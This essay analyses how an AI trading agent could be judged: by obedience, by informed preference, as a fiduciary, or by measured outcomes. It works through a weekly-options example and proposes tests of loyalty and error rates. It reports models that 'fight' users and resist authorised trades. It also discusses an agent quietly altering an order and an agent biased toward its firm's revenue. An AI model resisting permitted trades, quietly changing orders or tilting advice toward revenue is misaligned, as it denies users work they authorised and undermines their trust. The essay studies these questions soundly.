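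Suppose an investor sees only the names and past returns of two nearly identical index funds and picks the one that charges 0.50% a year over the one that charges 0.05%. When the app also shows each fund's yearly cost in dollars, the investor picks the cheaper one. The investor says they first chose the more expensive fund because they thought it held better stocks. Since that belief was false, an adviser can discount the first choice and recommend the cheaper fund.

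Even here the adviser needs to know whether the investor already owns the expensive fund. Selling it could bring a tax bill larger than the savings in fees, in which case keeping it makes sense but buying more doesn't.

Someone who spends $20 a week for fun on options that lose 5% on average is paying $1 a week for the excitement, which is less than most hobbies cost. If they know the odds, Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives no reason to discount the choice, though an adviser judged purely on returns would try to stop them. If they expect to get rich, the adviser should correct that belief and then see whether they still want to buy the options.

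The rule is hard to apply because an adviser rarely sees someone make the same choice in different settings. A chatbot could easily create those settings by asking again the next day or by showing a possible loss in dollars instead of percentages. But the company would pick the settings, and could pick ones that lead to the answer it wants.

### Forty percent of savings in weekly options

Imagine that a user with $50,000 in savings has been losing money all month. They tell their trading agent, "Put 40% of my savings into weekly options." These options expire within a week, so the user has to keep buying new ones to stay in the market. As a hypothetical, assume they lose 5% a week on average. The average amount left after *n* weeks is:

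Amount left = $20,000 × 0.95ⁿ

After 52 weeks that is about 7% of the stake, or $1,390, so the user has lost about 37% of their total savings.

The average loss understates the bet's risk. Suppose that each week the options have a 47.5% chance of doubling the user's money and otherwise expire worthless. The average loss is still 5% a week, but a user who reinvests everything has only a 2.4% chance of having any of the stake left after five weeks.

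The instruction is also ambiguous. The user may mean to invest $20,000 once, or to keep 40% of their savings in options at all times. In the second case, the agent would top up the options each week from the rest of the savings. The total would shrink by 2% a week on average, leaving about $17,500 of the $50,000 after a year. OpenAI tells models to ask before taking a costly action if the instruction is unclear, so even an obedient agent should ask which the user meant.

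Once that is clear, the agent could do any of four things:

| Standard | Execute | Warn, then execute | Propose a limit or delay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the user asks | Best | Acceptable if brief | Acceptable if the user can decline | Wrong |
| Follow informed preference | Wrong if the user misjudges the odds | Right if the user understands and still wants it | Best while their understanding is in doubt | Wrong if an informed user would go ahead |
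| Act as a fiduciary | Wrong | Probably too weak for 40% of savings | Best | Defensible if the user can't afford the loss |
| Maximize measured outcomes | Worst | Poor if most users go ahead | Good if users accept | Best, unless users place the trade themselves |

If the agent is judged by the user's informed preferences, the user's recent losses matter. Those losses don't change the odds of the next bet, so a user who would have put 2% in options last month but wants to put in 40% today has made conflicting choices. The conflict alone doesn't show which choice to discount, because the user may have learned something in between. The agent could ask how likely the user thinks they are to lose everything within five weeks, which is harder to dismiss than a paragraph about risk. If the user says "maybe one in five", the request rests on a mistake, because the chance in the doubling example above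 is far higher. The agent would have much less reason to resist a user who accurately answers "almost certain, but I can afford it".

Erickson suggests that a fiduciary consider how severe and how likely a harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it falls on other people. A 37% loss of savings is severe, and it could hurt a partner or children who depend on the money. Erickson would still let a fiduciary chatbot give people information about gambling, and have it suggest a helpline if they show clear signs of a problem. By the same reasoning, an agent could explain how weekly options work and propose a limit of 2% of savings, or $1,000. At the hypothetical rate of loss, the user would then lose about $930 over the year instead of $18,600.

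Refusing a trade seems to produce the best measured outcomes only if the refusal prevents it. The user can still place the order by hand in the broker's app within a minute, and may disconnect the agent out of annoyance. Gaudeul and Giannetti found people more willing to accept an algorithm they could override, so a limit that users can override might save them more money than a refusal.

A delay can also harm the user. Waiting a day does little harm to someone trying to win back a loss, who may change their mind, but it could ruin the plan of someone who needs the options as insurance before a company reports earnings tomorrow. The agent should ask what the trade is for before it suggests waiting.

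OpenAI's rules fit best with proposing a limit and then carrying out the order if the user insists. The agent and user are supposed to agree on which tasks the agent may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop for approval. The agent must stay within those terms even if going outside them would help the user, so it couldn't quietly buy fewer options or put the money in an index fund. OpenAI also wants agents to favor actions they can reverse. Nobody can reverse an option that has expired, so there is good reason to confirm an unusually large order. But OpenAI warns that asking for approval too often can teach people to approve everything automatically.

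### Models that "fight" over trades

Some models already seem to resist trading. On Robinhood's July 2026 earnings call, analyst Devin Ryan asked what the company was learning from customers who used AI agents and how their investments were performing. Chief executive Vlad Tenev gave no performance figures. He said that connecting an outside agent took technical skill and that many models weren't familiar with being used for trading. "So, sometimes they'll fight you," he said, according to Robinhood's transcript. He said a model might reply that it didn't really want to trade, and the customer would have to work hard to change that. Robinhood was working on both problems, he said.

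If an agent should do what the user asks, this resistance is a defect and Robinhood is right to fix it. The customer has opened a separate account, put money in it and given the agent permission to trade, so their wishes are clear.

Under the informed-preference standard, whether a model's resistance helps users depends on which trades it resists. Tenev described a reluctance to trade at all, which would block a sensible rebalancing as readily as a reckless bet and so protect users only by accident. Resistance would be useful if it were stronger when a user had misunderstood a trade than when they hadn't.

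Under a fiduciary standard, it matters more who decides how much to reduce an agent's resistance to customers' orders. Robinhood earns more when its customers trade more, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether agents are too hesitant, though it may be right that they are. An independent reviewer could check this by reading a sample of the refused orders and counting how many were sensible.

Robinhood could measure how the resistance affects customers' results by giving a randomly chosen group a more hesitant agent and comparing them with everyone else. The answer to Ryan's question about performance would matter more than how hard customers had to work.

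### Conflicts without harm

The philosopher Lange (2026) gives the fullest account of AI companies as fiduciaries in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. In Lange's view, the company behind an assistant owes the duty, not the software. The duty arises when a company designs a product that invites people to rely on it to act in their interest, and they reasonably do. The company couldn't remove the duty by denying it in a contract. A single question might not create a fiduciary relationship, but months of use with saved personal details would.

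If two companies share control, each has duties for the part it controls. For a trading agent, the developer would be responsible for the model's training, and the broker for the agent's tools and default approval setting.

Lange sets out four duties:

- **Loyalty** means not putting the company's interests ahead of the user's.
- **Care** means acting competently, which includes looking for harm that users can't see themselves.
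- **Candor** means telling users what they need to know, including when the system changes in an important way.
- **Good faith** means changing the system only for purposes that fit what users signed up for.

Lange argues that a company breaches its duty of care if it could find out whether its product harms people and doesn't look, even if it would have found no harm. This would matter a great deal for brokers, because a broker that holds the trading records of everyone who uses its agent could easily check whether they trade too much.

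Lange's most controversial claim is that a conflict of interest can breach loyalty even if nobody loses anything. The example is a trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from. Both the business and the client do well, but the trustee has still done wrong because the client could no longer rely on her judgment.

There is a good practical argument for allowing objections to investment advice before clients can show a loss. Market noise can hide the cost of bad advice, so the firm would nearly always win if clients had to show a loss first.

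Lange argues that loyalty doesn't forbid profit or commercial considerations, so a commercial adviser isn't in breach just because its company wants to make money. The company is disloyal when it lets its own interest shape the product at the user's expense. Whether it does can depend on what it optimizes. Training on a signal that tracks users' benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to benefit, so relying on them is mainly a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings are misleading and ignores this because a fix would reduce engagement. Measures tied to revenue or retention do create a conflict. For an investment adviser, the three kinds of signal might be returns after costs, thumbs-up ratings and the number of trades.

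Lange says companies should eliminate or neutralize such conflicts, as the SEC proposed in 2023. They could neutralize a conflict by keeping staff responsible for engagement away from training decisions and letting outsiders review those decisions. If they can neither eliminate nor neutralize a conflict, they should stop the activity. Lange thinks AI makes this harder because a human adviser's commission is separate from her advice, while a commercial assistant's engagement target may have helped shape its answers.

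A broker can reduce its conflict of interest simply by leaving trade counts out of an AI adviser's training. But if it built ten versions and launched the one that brought in the most revenue, it could end up with much the same product as if it had trained on trade counts. To eliminate the conflict, it would also have to keep revenue out of the decision about which version to launch.

Erickson would let a company disclose some conflicts instead of removing them. The experiments on conflicted chatbots support Lange's stricter view, since general notices did little to protect investors. The claim about conflicts without harm is a convincing reason to regulate how firms build advisers, but a weaker reason to compensate a particular client, who may have lost nothing.

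### Autonomy and the power to define welfare

A fiduciary AI could easily become paternalistic, overriding people for their own good. Erickson argues that it should refuse only egregious requests, such as illegal ones, and otherwise advise. For example, it could tell an adult about vaping products and mention the risks. This protects autonomy in easy cases, but Erickson leaves hard cases to judgment in context. A trading agent has to make thousands of those judgments a day.

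Lange gives users more grounds to object. Suppose a developer makes its assistant push back more often because it thinks this is better for people, even though it expects to lose engagement, and it announces the change and the reasons in advance. Lange still considers this a breach of good faith, even if the developer is right about what helps users, because users never authorized the developer to impose its view of how they should live. Lange would accept a change that the law requires.

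On this view, a model company couldn't simply retrain existing users' agents to resist options trades. But it could sell a new agent that resisted them from the start, because Lange gives developers wide freedom in a product's original design. The protection therefore depends heavily on when someone signed up, and a developer could get around it by closing the old product and launching another.

Letting users set their own limits avoids much of this problem, and Lange recommends offering configurable alternatives. In a calm month, a user could tell the agent never to put more than 5% of their savings in options, and to wait two days before accepting a higher limit. When the agent later holds back an order, it gives the calm decision priority over the angry one, but it does so on the user's own instruction.

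The model will also make mistakes. Say that 50 out of every 1,000 orders are errors, and the agent catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the sensible orders. It will flag 45 errors and 95 sensible orders, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. Whether it should act on them depends on the costs:

Intervene if (chance of an error × harm prevented) > (chance of a sensible order × cost of interfering)

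In this example, the chance that a flagged order is an error is 32%. A one-minute question is clearly worth asking if it would prevent $500 of harm when the order is an error and cost a sensible user $1 of their time. A refusal that would prevent the same $500 but cost a sensible user $400 has an expected benefit of about $161 and an expected cost of about $271, so the agent shouldn't refuse. A model that is worse at spotting errors should use milder interventions.

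The most serious objection to judging an adviser by user welfare is that the developer gets to define welfare. Lange admits that the developer has to judge whether someone has a real preference or fails to see their own problem. The suggested remedy is independent review by people with no commercial stake. That helps with bias toward profit, but the reviewers' own opinions about money could still influence their judgments.

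This power is easier to limit in investing than in most areas of life, because many of the clearest errors are about facts. An outsider can check a fee or the odds of losing everything, but not how much of their savings a person ought to spend on excitement. A company whose agent intervened forcefully only over factual mistakes would have much less room to impose its values, but the agent would also leave some people free to make themselves poor.

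### Turning the standards into measurements

Obedience is simple to measure by checking how often the orders an agent places match what the user asked for, but the other standards take more work to measure.

The clearest measure of informed preference is an error rate, which should have two parts. One is the share of clear errors that the adviser fails to prevent, such as buying the worse of two funds that hold the same stocks. The other is the share of sensible requests that it blocks or talks people out of. A firm that reported only missed errors could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Testers should include unusual requests that have good reasons, such as buying options to protect shares held elsewhere.

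Regret after explanation is a measure for choices with no single right answer. After the user decides, but before anyone knows how the investment turns out, someone with no stake in the decision explains the costs and odds and offers to cancel the trade for free. The regret rate is the share of people who accept. The offer comes before the outcome because people regret bets that lose, even good ones, and rarely regret bad bets that win. A comparison group should choose without the adviser and get the same explanation, since some people would change their minds anyway. The measure will miss people who defend a choice because they have already made it.

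To measure returns after costs, researchers should assign advisers at random and adjust for risk. They should include the user's accounts at other firms where possible, since an adviser could look good by handling the safe trades while the user gambles elsewhere. They should also count fees, spreads and subscriptions directly. The benchmark should depend on the user's goals. Money for next year's house deposit belongs in something safe, so an adviser that put it there shouldn't score worse when stocks rise.

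A test of loyalty would check whether the advice changes when the firm's revenue does. Testers would send the chatbot the same questions about the same two funds, and change only which fund pays the firm more:

Revenue sensitivity = share of answers recommending fund A when A pays the firm more − share recommending A when B pays the firm more

If those shares are 62% and 48%, the score is 14 percentage points, when it should be close to zero. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,570 answers in each version, which would be easy to collect from a chatbot but nearly impossible to collect from human advisers.

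In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) gave GPT-5 nano the same invented facts about products unrelated to investing and told it to act either as a general assistant or as a sales representative. It proposed a concrete next step in all five scenarios as a sales representative and in two as an assistant, but it clearly picked the right product in three of five in both roles. Tannenbaum works for a company with an interest in AI sales tools, and five scenarios are far too few to show whether the advice got worse. Still, changing the model's role while keeping the products the same is a good method.

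Changing a line in the instructions may not be enough to test a real broker's model. If the model learned to favor a fund during training, it could keep recommending that fund regardless of the revenue stated in the test, and would score zero despite the bias. Testers would also need to compare versions that the firm trained with and without revenue data, or see whether the advice shifts after the firm signs a new deal with a fund company. A good score applies only to the version tested. A firm that still profits from one answer could bring the bias back with its next update, so it should have to repeat the test after every update.
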